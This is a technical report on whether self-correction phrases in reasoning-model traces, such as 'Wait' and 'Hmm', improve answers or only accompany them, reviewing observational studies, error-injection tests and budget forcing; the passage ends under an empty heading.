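# Do self-correction phrases in reasoning traces cause better answers or only accompany them?

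## The phrases, and what it would mean for them to cause a better answer

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long working before giving an answer. This working is called the reasoning trace, or in many papers the chain of thought. On mathematics and programming problems, a trace can run to thousands of words. Partway through a calculation, the text often says "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" or "let me double-check" and then goes back over something. In this report, a marker is any word or phrase that signals doubt, checking or a change of course. Reflection is text that re-examines earlier work, with or without a marker.

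It matters in practice whether the markers help produce better answers or only appear alongside whatever does. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inherited, Not Invented* that some methods for estimating a model's uncertainty count markers as doubt, and that safety monitors read traces full of them. Markers also tend to come with a paragraph of rechecking, which takes time and money.

*Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows two models' solutions to the same problem, which is to find the coefficient of x²y⁶ in the expansion of (3x/5 − y/2)⁸. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, quotes the binomial theorem, substitutes, gets 63/400 and writes some Python to confirm it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a model of the same size that DeepSeek fine-tuned on traces from its much larger model R1. It also gets 63/400, but its solution opens with "Okay,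 so I need to find", includes "Hmm" and "But wait", and near the end reads "Wait, just to make sure I didn't make any mistakes".

Researchers do not agree on which words count as self-correction phrases, so two papers about "reflection words" may cover rather different words. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a 2025 study of R1's traces, gives "wait" and "alternatively" as typical signs of reconsidering. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, take words that often open reflective sentences and are more common in reflective responses than in others. That rule selects "Wait", "Hmm" and "Oops", but also "I", "Let" and "Using". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, excluded "wait" from their keyword list because it too often appeared without any reflection in the models they studied.

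### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the question and everything written so far, and computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(next token = v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. It repeats this until it draws a token that ends the response or the token budget runs out.

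Once "Wait" is in the trace, it is part of the input to every later token and can change what follows, just as a miscopied number can. But the probability of "Wait" depended on the text before it. If the model's internal activations register a slip in an earlier line, they do so before the word appears. Each extra token also requires another run through the network, so a longer trace gives the model more computation before it has to answer, whatever the extra tokens are.

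### The "aha moment"

The markers became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper describes a preliminary model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company made by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had only learned to continue text. Simple rules rewarded correct final answers and the required format, without favouring any way of reasoning. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

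Partway through training, a version of DeepSeek's model was working on the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, reached a quartic, and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Then it started over from the original equation. DeepSeek reported that the use of "wait" rose suddenly during training and took this as evidence that reinforcement learning alone had led the model to rethink its work.

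The phrase spread quickly. About a week later, To Vima carried a news story that opened with the "Aha!" moment and applied it to the financial markets too. Zeng, Huang and colleagues repeated the training recipe on a 7-billion-parameter model and reported seeing the same moment after just a few training steps.

The example shows less than its reputation suggests. In the excerpt DeepSeek printed, the algebra before the "Wait" is correct. The model then restarts and repeats the first squaring, and the excerpt ends as it considers squaring again, so a reader cannot tell whether the restart changed anything. The timing of the rise in "wait" is also hard to interpret. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the word was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and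 spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped. Longer responses would contain more uses of "wait" even if the word were no more frequent per token.

A pilot study by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, found self-correction in several base models before any reinforcement learning. The group then ran DeepSeek-V3-Base itself on 500 mathematics questions and reported that it already produced "Aha" and "wait". By October 2026, Kou and colleagues had traced "wait" through the training histories of many open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs on base models that lacked the word, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, and "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. In models that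 do write it often, it mostly came in with training data that contained reasoning traces.

The conversational tone of the finished R1, as opposed to R1-Zero, was partly a product decision. DeepSeek had human annotators rewrite traces in a natural first-person style, gave those to a language model as examples for rewriting more, and fine-tuned on the result. The *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* supplement says that the style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users" and attributes it mainly to the company's own engineering. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek toned down the human-like descriptions after peer reviewers commented.

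### From a hard problem to an answer

None of this history settles what the word does once a model has it. For that it helps to lay out the path along which a marker could matter:

problem difficulty → internal state → marker → text that follows → answer

There is some evidence for the early links. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) compared a base model with a reasoning model made from it, and found that the base model rarely writes out reflection, but its activations already separate reflective from non-reflective states. Yang and colleagues found that sentences containing markers or self-questioning have lower average probability than their neighbours, a rough sign of uncertainty. Their evidence that difficulty raises uncertainty is mixed. The reasoning models became less certain as arithmetic puzzles got harder, but more certain as logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars got harder,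 possibly because the harder logic puzzles contain more given statements to repeat.

The arrows can also skip steps. A hard problem lowers accuracy whether or not the trace contains "Wait", and an internal state of uncertainty could lead straight to a recheck without a marker. There are at least four accounts of what a marker does, depending on which arrows represent the strongest effects.

**The word triggers checking.** In the model's training data, writers who write "Wait" usually go on to find a problem, so a model that has written "Wait" is likely to continue with a recheck it would not otherwise have done.

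**The word is a symptom.** On this view, the model is already uncertain and would have rechecked its work without the word. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) defend a pessimistic version, in which mid-trace changes of course are symptoms of unstable inference and seldom help.

**The word buys computation.** "Wait" keeps the trace going, and any other way of keeping it going for as long would do as well.

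**The word and its check are decoration.** The answer is in effect already fixed, and the recheck repeats it in different words.

These accounts come apart when an experimenter changes the trace:

| If the word... | Add it | Ban it | Put a neutral word in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| triggers checking | More rechecks, and more errors caught | Fewer rechecks, lower accuracy | Much of the benefit goes |
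| is a symptom | Little gain where there was no uncertainty | Rechecks continue in other words, accuracy holds | The recheck follows anyway |
| buys computation | Gains that track the added length | Losses that track the lost length | Same benefit if the trace runs as long |
| is decoration, with its check | Longer trace, same accuracy | Shorter trace, same accuracy | Same accuracy |

The second and fourth rows are easy to confuse because banning the word doesn't lower accuracy in either. Telling them apart requires removing the whole recheck. Accuracy should fall if the recheck helps and the word is only a symptom of it, but should stay the same if the recheck has no effect either. More than one account can also be true of the same trace, since one "Wait" could set off a useful correction while the next five do nothing.

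The last column is the easiest for experimenters to leave out. Yu and colleagues are an exception among the experiments that ban phrases. Besides the markers, they banned random words such as "near" and "large", and ordinary words as frequent as the markers, to see whether any disruption of the vocabulary has the same effect.

### Why counting markers is not enough

One way to test whether markers help is to compare the accuracy of traces with and without them. This is an observation, because the researcher records what the model does without intervening. It can badly mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, once each.

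| Invented data | Traces with markers | Traces without markers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 19 of 20 correct (95%) | 72 of 80 correct (90%) |
| Hard problems | 32 of 80 correct (40%) | 6 of 20 correct (30%) |
| All problems | 51 of 100 correct (51%) | 78 of 100 correct (78%) |

Traces with markers do better by 5 points on easy problems and by 10 on hard ones. In the bottom row, which combines the two, they do worse by 27 points, because most markers appear on hard problems, which the model usually gets wrong regardless. Difficulty is a confounder here, a common cause of both the marker and the wrong answer, so the bottom row alone would make markers look harmful.

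The same distortion appears in real data, in a milder form. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with reinforcement learning and had another language model label changes of reasoning strategy in its traces. (A change of strategy is narrower than a marker, although they used cue words to find candidates.) In mathematics, at one sampling setting, traces with such a change were 11.8 points less accurate. When the comparison held the problem fixed, the gap was about 6 points. Roughly half of the original gap therefore arose because the changes occurred more often on harder problems. The other half remained, so the effect did not change sign as it does in the invented example.

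Liu and colleagues held the problem fixed more directly by sampling 100 responses per question from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and comparing, within each question, responses with reflection to those without it. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate.

Controlling for the problem still leaves a confounder, the state of the individual trace. Of 100 attempts at one problem, some make a mistake in the second line, and those probably contain more "Waits" than the rest. A marker could then help in every trace where it appears and still look useless, just as people who have just seen a doctor are on average less healthy than people who have not.

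An intervention avoids this problem because the experimenter sets the marker and lets the model continue from there. In the cleanest form, the experimenter makes two copies of an unfinished trace, adds "Wait" to the end of one and a neutral word to the end of the other, and has the model finish each copy many times. The problem and the earlier text, including any mistakes, are identical, so a difference in accuracy has to come from the word. Experiments in this field intervene at different points in the chain. Budget forcing blocks a model's attempt to stop and appends "Wait"; suppression makes chosen words impossible or less likely; steering adds a direction to the internal activations behind those words.

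An intervention still needs the right comparison. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also let their model answer once, then queried it again with a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass caused this gain, but it was compared only with the first pass, and it also added computation. Without a comparison to a second pass with a neutral cue, the 8.4-point gain fits the trigger account and the computation account equally well.

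### Necessary, sufficient, or helpful on average

"Do the markers cause better answers?" could also mean three different things, each of which needs different evidence. A marker is necessary if the model cannot reach the good answer without it. It is sufficient if adding it alone produces the good answer. It is helpful on average if adding it raises overall accuracy across many problems, even if it does harm on some of them.

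There is already evidence against the claim that models in general need self-correction phrases to answer well. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, one of the systems that Kou and colleagues examined, scores 91.4% on MATH-500 but wrote "wait" only 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens, and other reflection phrases did not take its place. However, a model trained on thousands of traces full of "Wait" might depend on the word even though Open-Reasoner-Zero, which never acquired the habit of using it, does not. The only way to find out is to prevent the model that has the habit from using the word.

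The claim that a self-correction phrase is sufficient for a better answer is very strong, and probably no one holds it without qualification. For example, a model that lacks the theorem a problem requires will not gain it by generating the word "Wait".

Most of the current disagreement is about the average effect, which combines corrections with new errors. In the second-pass experiment, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. In the pilot study, Liu and colleagues sorted one base model's reflections into four kinds: those that confirmed a right answer, corrected a wrong one, introduced an error into a right one, or repeated themselves without reaching an answer. Qwen Pilot (2026), a group at the Chinese company Alibaba, uses the term "Oops Moment" for cases where a model has the right result and a redundant recheck changes it. The average gain therefore depends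 on how often the first attempt is wrong, which differs between models and between sets of problems. A marker that helps a weak model on competition problems could easily hurt a strong one on school arithmetic.

### Why nearly all the evidence comes from open models

To add "Wait" in the middle of a trace, an experimenter must be able to write into the trace. Banning the word requires changing the token probabilities, and steering requires access to the activations. Companies that sell closed models generally let outsiders only send a question and read the reply, sometimes with a summary of the trace, so nearly all the experiments use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Tracing where a word came from requires developers to release more than the final parameters. Kou and colleagues relied on published checkpoints from the middle of training, such as those for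 the OLMo-3 models.

Many of these models are small. Yu and colleagues used versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and most of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's traces come from a model with 1.5 billion. Many also share training data. The "R1-Distill" models, which appear in many of the papers, all learned from the same DeepSeek collection of about 800,000 examples, mostly R1-style reasoning traces. Because these models learned to use "Wait" from the same data, similar responses to its removal are weaker confirmation than the number of models suggests.

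## When models write these phrases, and what usually follows

Models that write self-correction phrases write them often. Kou and colleagues counted 3.4 uses of "wait" per thousand tokens when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B worked through GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On the 2025 AIME they counted 6.0, or about sixty in a 10,000-token trace. Because the phrases occur so often naturally, researchers can learn a fair amount without adding or banning any, by looking at what comes before them and what happens to the answer afterwards.

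### Solutions with more markers are more often wrong

The largest count comes from *Funnel of Thoughts* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to reduce the computation needed for majority voting. In majority voting, a model solves the same problem many times and the most common answer wins, so an early sign that a solution is likely to fail would help. Six open reasoning models each attempted 600 competition mathematics problems 32 times, which gave 115,200 solutions. Park and colleagues counted how often 21 "hesitation markers" appeared per 1,000 characters in each solution. Correct solutions averaged 3.46, wrong ones 6.14, and solutions that never reached an answer 6.93. The correlation between this density and correctness was −0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1.

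Accuracy falls mostly among the solutions with the highest density of self-correction phrases. If the solutions are sorted by density into ten equal groups, accuracy is 96.9% in the lowest group and still 93.0% in the seventh, then drops to 89.1%, 80.1% and 65.6% in the last three. A moderate amount of hesitation is therefore almost no help in predicting whether the answer is right.

The correlation also depends on which words are on the list. "Perhaps", which expresses uncertainty but doesn't announce a self-correction, has the strongest negative correlation (−0.43). The correlation is −0.29 for "Wait," and only −0.09 for "Alternatively". Solutions with more uses of "Mistake", "Oh" and "Hmm" were more often correct. Park and colleagues think these words more often mark productive self-correction, and they left them off the list. The −0.30 figure therefore describes words chosen because each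 was negatively related to correctness in the same data. A list of all self-correction phrases would probably give a weaker correlation.

The pattern also varies by model. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, wrong solutions had 2.3 times the marker density of correct ones. For Qwen3-30B, one of the strongest of the six models, the ratio was 1.05, or almost no difference.

Then there is length. Wrong solutions were nearly three times as long as correct ones (16,128 tokens against 5,575), so perhaps density only looks informative because hesitant solutions run long. A partial correlation checks this by removing the part of the relationship that passes through a third quantity. With d for density, c for correctness and l for final length:

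r(d,c given l) = [r(d,c) − r(d,l) · r(c,l)] / √[(1 − r(d,l)²)(1 − r(c,l)²)]

Suppose the density of self-correction phrases correlates at −0.30 with correctness and at 0.40 with length, while length correlates at −0.70 with correctness. All three values lie within the ranges that Park and colleagues report for the six models on AIME 2024. The numerator of the partial correlation between density and correctness, controlling for length, is then −0.30 + 0.28 = −0.02, and the partial correlation is −0.03. The actual partial correlations ranged from −0.24 to +0.10, so once length is known, density adds little information about correctness, and the direction of the relationship varies by model.

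The phrases could still make answers worse. If writing "Wait" helps make a trace longer, and the extra length leads to wrong answers, then controlling for length hides that effect. Harder problems could also produce both longer traces and more of these phrases, as in the earlier confounding example. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

The voting experiment comes closer to a fair comparison, because it ranks each solution only against others to the same problem. At three points in the process, Park and colleagues discarded the third or so of the remaining solutions with the highest marker density, then took a vote among the rest. The vote was right for 94.61% of the 3,600 combinations of model and problem, against 93.94% when they discarded solutions at random, a difference of 24 combinations. When they kept every finished answer and discarded only solutions still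 running, the figures were 94.47% and 94.38%. Much of the original advantage probably came from keeping finished solutions, which tend to be short and correct. Marker density was little help in choosing among solutions still running on the same problem.

### Changes of strategy, and a definition of "Aha!"

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, who looked for changes of strategy and not just for the words, also wrote down what an "Aha!" moment would have to be. Their definition applies to one problem q and one checkpoint k, a version of the model saved during training. Three conditions must hold:

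1. P_i(correct | q) < δ₁ for every earlier checkpoint i. The model used to fail on this problem.
2. P_i(shift | q) < δ₂ for every earlier checkpoint i. It also used to change strategy on it rarely.
3. P_k(correct | q, shift) − P_k(correct | q) > δ₃. Now, attempts with a change of strategy succeed more often than attempts in general.

They varied δ₁ and δ₂ between 0 and 2/8, set δ₃ just above zero, and made eight attempts per problem at each sampling setting. Across all tasks and settings combined, their detector found such moments in 1.79% of samples.

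That rarity is limited evidence about self-correction, because the definition covers only breakthroughs on problems the model had failed at every earlier checkpoint. A model that regularly catches its own slips on problems it half knows would fail the first condition and probably the second. The third condition can be too lenient, because one lucky attempt out of eight satisfies it if that attempt happens to include a change of strategy.

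The results for all changes of strategy, "Aha!" or not, are more useful. They occurred in about 6.3% of traces. For the main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 2.57% in traces with a change and 16.44% in traces without one. Most of that gap comes from pooling three very different tasks. About 83% of the traces with a change come from Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved under any circumstances. The separate tasks give a fairer picture:

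| Model and task | Traces with a change of strategy | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 33.8% | 65.8% |

In mathematics, traces with a strategy change are correct less often in every model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap again roughly halves, from 18 points to about 8, when traces for the same problem are compared. In crosswords, traces with a strategy change do better, but the difference is no longer distinguishable from chance when traces for the same clue are compared. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1, but they report its rate of strategy changes as at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another, so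 the DeepSeek-R1 result deserves little weight.

Uncertain traces contain more changes of strategy in some tasks and fewer in others, which suggests that these changes are not simply a symptom of uncertainty. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p over the probabilities of the next token, averaged over the trace. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token. For each increase of one standard deviation in entropy, the odds of a strategy change roughly doubled in crosswords and rose by about a fifth in Rush Hour, but fell by about 40% in mathematics. The researchers suggest the odds fell in mathematics because very uncertain traces there wander without ever clearly changing strategy.

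Mathematics traces with a change of strategy were less accurate than those without one, by 7 points in the most uncertain fifth of traces and by 23 points in the rest. With the problem held fixed, the gap in the most uncertain fifth was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A change of strategy therefore looks roughly neutral when uncertainty about the next word was high, and worse when it was lower.

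GPT-4o did the labelling here, and it agreed well with a human majority on MATH-500 (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But a labeller can agree fairly well on single items and still get a trend wrong. Kou and colleagues had a panel label 60 sentences from an early and a late version of one model, and the estimated share of sentences that revise something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. When one language-model judge labelled the same sentences, the estimate fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge's labels correctly showed a rise.

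### What one "Wait" says about the line before it

All of these correlations relate a marker to a final answer that may come thousands of tokens later. A marker's connection to the step just before it should be stronger, and Kou and colleagues tested this directly. For each problem, they took a series of correct opening steps and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They let the model continue both versions and recorded whether a marker appeared within two sentences.

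The test yields two rates. The hit rate, HR, is how often the marker follows an error. The false-alarm rate, FA, is how often it follows a clean opening. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, turns these into two separate measures:

d' = z(HR) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d' measures how well the marker separates errors from correct steps, and is zero if the marker follows both equally often. The criterion c measures the model's overall tendency to write the marker, with or without an error. It is high when the model seldom writes the marker and negative when the model writes it often.

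The main subject was OLMo-3 RL-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI made by applying reinforcement learning directly to its OLMo-3 base model. Unlike most bases, this one already wrote "wait" often. The results for "wait" alone were:

| Version | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after a clean opening | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 base | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
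| Final RL-Zero checkpoint | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

For the final checkpoint, z(0.737) is about 0.63 and z(0.254) about −0.66, which gives d' = 1.29.

The two openings differ only in the error, so the error must be what makes the word more likely. This is causal evidence for an early step, from the mistake to the marker, and it fits the trigger account and the symptom account equally well.

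Kou and colleagues had expected "wait" to lose meaning during reinforcement learning, as words that become very frequent tend to do in human languages. "Going to", for example, lost its sense of physical movement when it became a way of marking the future. They predicted more false alarms and no gain in sensitivity. False alarms did rise, but so did sensitivity. It also rose, from 0.57 to 1.09, when they counted every kind of revision marker instead of "wait" alone.

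The chance that a "wait" follows an error depends on how common errors are. Suppose 10% of steps are wrong, so 1,000 steps include 100 errors and 900 correct steps. The final checkpoint would write "wait" after about 74 of the errors and 229 of the correct steps, so 24% of its uses would follow an error. The base model would write it after 47 errors and 179 correct steps, which gives 21%. For both models, a step followed by "wait" is therefore more than twice as likely to be wrong as the average step, but about three-quarters of these steps are still correct. If only 2% of steps were wrong, about 6% of the final checkpoint's uses would follow an error.

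Training barely changed how reliably a "wait" indicates an error in the step before it, because the model wrote "wait" after more correct steps as well as more wrong ones. The absence of a "wait" became a better sign that the step was right. Under the same 10% assumption, a step with no "wait" after it has a 6.8% chance of being wrong in the base model and 3.8% in the final checkpoint.

For example, both versions raised false alarms on a problem they solved. The base model wrote "wait" 10 times in 2,162 tokens, in sentences like "Wait, is that correct?" The final checkpoint wrote it 36 times in 2,764 tokens, including in the sentence "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

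These numbers don't carry over to other models, or to other ways of training the same one. In OLMo-3.1 32B Think, where reinforcement learning came after fine-tuning, the sensitivity of revision markers changed little (0.97 to 0.86) and the criterion rose slightly instead of falling. The test also covers only arithmetic errors that someone else inserted. A model's own mistakes are steps it assigned enough probability to write, so it may well be worse at detecting them, and a badly chosen method is harder to detect than an arithmetic error.

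### The answer seldom changes

Looking at points where the model already has an answer helps show what follows the markers. An answer proposal is a sentence in a trace that states a candidate answer at which the model could stop. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, with between 7 and 685 billion parameters. They used another language model to mark every line that proposed an answer, and human checkers accepted about 94% of a sample of its marks. They counted everything between one proposal and the next as a reflection.

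Kang and colleagues call a reflection confirmatory if it keeps the previous answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Over 90% of all reflections were confirmatory. The rest changed a wrong answer to a right one, a wrong answer to a different wrong one, or a right answer to a wrong one. Changes from wrong to right were mostly under 2% of reflections.

A year later, *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in three 32-billion-parameter models, on science and general-knowledge questions as well as mathematics. The study used a stricter rule that did not count "Maybe the answer is X" as a proposal.

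| Model | Traces with a single unique answer | Average number of proposals in those traces |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 84.4% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 |

The typical trace reaches an answer and then reaches the same answer several more times. About 3% of traces went through three or more different answers, and in Olmo these traces averaged 26.6 proposals. Cheng and colleagues kept only traces that finished within the token limit, which probably removed some of those that changed answers most often.

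They also looked at the word that followed each proposal. After a proposal in the middle of a trace, the model wrote "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or something similar at least half the time. After the final proposal, it did so in about 2% of cases or fewer. This contrast follows largely from the definitions, so it isn't strong evidence that the word keeps the trace going. The final proposal is the one after which the model stopped, and a model that has just written "Wait" rarely stops there.

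To test whether the model is less confident at the proposals where it continues, Cheng and colleagues inserted a sentence after each proposal asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 9. Within a trace, the rank correlation between the rating and stopping was only 0.22, though even a perfect relationship could not have exceeded about 0.57 because most proposals are not final. Stated doubt plays some part in whether the model continues, but not a large one.

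Models also recheck their answers on easier problems. In six of the eight models that Kang and colleagues studied, solutions to MATH-500 problems contained more answer proposals than solutions to the much harder AIME 2024 problems. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 proposals on MATH-500 and 4.3 on AIME 2024.

All of these counts start at the first answer proposal, so they miss errors the model fixes earlier, such as a sign error in its algebra. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 10,723 tokens before its first proposal and 3,676 after it, so the counts exclude about three quarters of the trace. The injected-error test suggests that models write markers in response to mistakes in that earlier part.

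### Rare corrections can still matter

Most reflections have nothing to correct, so the fact that under 2% of them correct an answer doesn't mean reflection is nearly useless. If the first answer is right and the model rechecks it five times, all five reflections can at best confirm it.

Reflections can fix a large share of a model's mistakes even if very few of them change a wrong answer to a right one. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's first answer was right 92.2% of the time and its final answer 97.4%. That is a net gain of 26 correct solutions, or two thirds of the 39 that started out wrong. The model proposed an average of 6.9 answers per solution. Counting each one after the first as a reflection gives about 3,000 reflections, so the net gain was less than one correct solution per 100 reflections.

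One might expect the rare corrections to matter most on hard problems, where there are more mistakes to find. The detailed results of Kang and colleagues make it possible to check. Averaged over the eight models, they come out as follows:

| Problem set | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Gain in points | Net share of wrong first answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 0.6 | 2% |
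| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 2.1 | 5% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 0.6 | 5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 6.0 | 19% |
| MATH-500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 3.8 | 42% |

Rechecking after the first answer repaired almost no wrong answers on the AIME, even though its problems are among the hardest in the group. It repaired far more on MATH-500, the easiest set for these models. This is probably because rechecking catches slips, while a wrong answer to an AIME problem more often comes from a wrong idea, which the model repeats when it rechecks. Olympiad Bench falls in between, with many wrong first answers and a fair number of repairs.

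Some of the apparent repairs may be measurement errors. If the language model that labeled the proposals marked an intermediate number as an answer, the solution would seem to start wrong and then improve. About 6% of the marks are doubtful, so such errors could account for a good part of a 4-point gain on MATH-500. Some Olympiad Bench answers may also have several parts, in which case the first part alone would count as wrong.

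A more direct check is to stop the model at its first answer. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect answer proposals and used it to end Qwen3-8B's traces at the first one. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points on average, from 84.7% to 80.9%, while the traces became 30% shorter. This suggests that the text after the first answer sometimes improves accuracy. But stopping early lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 4.2 points, although the model's first and final answers there differed in accuracy by only 0.4 points. The detector judged sentences one at a time, so it probably sometimes stopped the model before it had reached an answer, which would explain part of the loss.

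There is also the case for confirming checks as insurance. Most insurance policies never pay out, and people still have reason to buy them if the price is right. Let a be the accuracy of the first answer, f the share of wrong first answers that checking repairs, and b the share of right ones that it spoils. The gain from checking is

(1 − a) · f − a · b

If a model's first answers are right 95% of the time and checking leads it to change 1% of those right answers to wrong ones, its accuracy falls by 0.95 percentage points. To make up for that, it has to correct 19% of its wrong first answers.

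On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B wrote 2,345 tokens per solution after its first answer, for a gain of 5.2 points, or about 45,000 tokens for each additional correct solution. The same calculation for AIME 2024 gives roughly 900,000 tokens. That figure is shaky because it rests on 30 problems and a gain of 0.4 points, but even if the gain were several times larger, each additional correct solution would still take many more tokens than on MATH-500.

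A check that confirms an answer can also give readers more reason to trust it, provided the check would have caught a mistake. If checking repairs two thirds of wrong answers and never changes a right answer to a wrong one, a confirmed answer from Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 has about a 97% chance of being right, up from 92%. At the repair rate for AIME 2024, confirmation raises the chance only from 81.7% to about 82%, so even a page of "let me double-check" followed by the same number adds almost no reason to trust the answer.

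## Adding "Wait" when a model tries to stop

Budget forcing inserts "Wait" at the point where the model would otherwise have finished, whereas models wrote all the phrases counted so far themselves. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *s1*, the same month DeepSeek published R1. They wanted the simplest possible imitation of OpenAI's o1, a closed model that became more accurate the longer it worked. They made a reasoning model, s1-32B, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on 1,000 questions with traces from one of Google's reasoning models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

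### How budget forcing works

A reasoning model marks the end of its trace with a special token and then writes the answer for the user. This end-of-thinking token has a score like any other token, so the software that runs the model can interfere with it. To lengthen a trace:

1. The model writes until the end-of-thinking token comes up as its next token.
2. The software blocks that token. Setting its score z to minus infinity makes exp(z) zero, so the token has no chance of appearing.
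3. The software appends "Wait" to the trace.
4. The model continues from the whole trace, which now ends in "Wait", until it tries to stop again. The software can then repeat the procedure or let the trace end.

To shorten a trace, the software counts tokens and, at the limit, inserts the end-of-thinking token itself, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:". The model then has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far.

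In the paper's example, s1-32B counts the r's in "raspberry". It goes through the word letter by letter, skips one r near the end, concludes that there are two, and tries to stop. After "Wait" is inserted, it rereads the question, spells the word again and gets three.

### Two problems out of thirty

Budget forcing raised s1-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 correct answers out of 30. Muennighoff and colleagues tried two, four and six extensions, and accuracy had leveled off by the sixth. Extending the reasoning too many times can send the model into repetitive loops.

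Thirty problems are too few to show much. If exactly two answers changed between right and wrong, and each change was equally likely to go in either direction, both would be improvements one time in four. In their paper, Muennighoff and colleagues give a 95% interval of −13.3 to +20.0 points for the true difference between two versions of the model whose scores were one AIME problem apart.

Accuracy rose less on the larger test sets, from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The upper limit on length accounts for some of this gain, because it makes a model stuck in a loop give its best guess. With the limit but no added "Wait", the scores were 93.0% and 57.6%.

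### A blocked stop, more text and a word

Budget forcing changes three things at once. The model can't stop where it otherwise would have, it writes more tokens and so uses more computation, and the new text begins with a particular word. Any of these could raise accuracy.

Muennighoff and colleagues ran one comparison that helps to separate them. They blocked the stop twice and appended either nothing or one of three words. Converted from percentages to numbers of correct answers, the results were:

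| At each of two attempted stops | AIME 2024 (of 30) | MATH-500 (of 500) | GPQA Diamond (of 198) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model stop | 15 | 465 | 114 |
| Block, append nothing | 15 | 451 | 109 |
| Block, append "Alternatively" | 15 | 461 | 118 |
| Block, append "Hmm" | 15 | 465 | 118 |
| Block, append "Wait" | 16 | 465 | 118 |

The paper concludes that "Wait" generally works best, but its lead over "Hmm" is one AIME problem. The result with no added word is more informative. When the model was made to continue without one, it lost 14 answers on MATH-500 and 5 on GPQA. A model that has finished and can't stop seems to do worse unless it is given a sensible way to continue, which both "Wait" and "Hmm" provide. Compared with letting the model stop, though, "Wait" gained nothing on MATH-500 and four answers on GPQA.

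In another test, Muennighoff and colleagues let s1-32B decide when to stop and resampled until a trace came in under a set length limit. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suspect that in short traces the model was mostly on the right track from the start, while in long ones it made mistakes and backtracked. This is the confounding described in the previous section, so the result is compatible with a small gain from forcing the model to continue.

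### Most of the curve comes from cutting traces short

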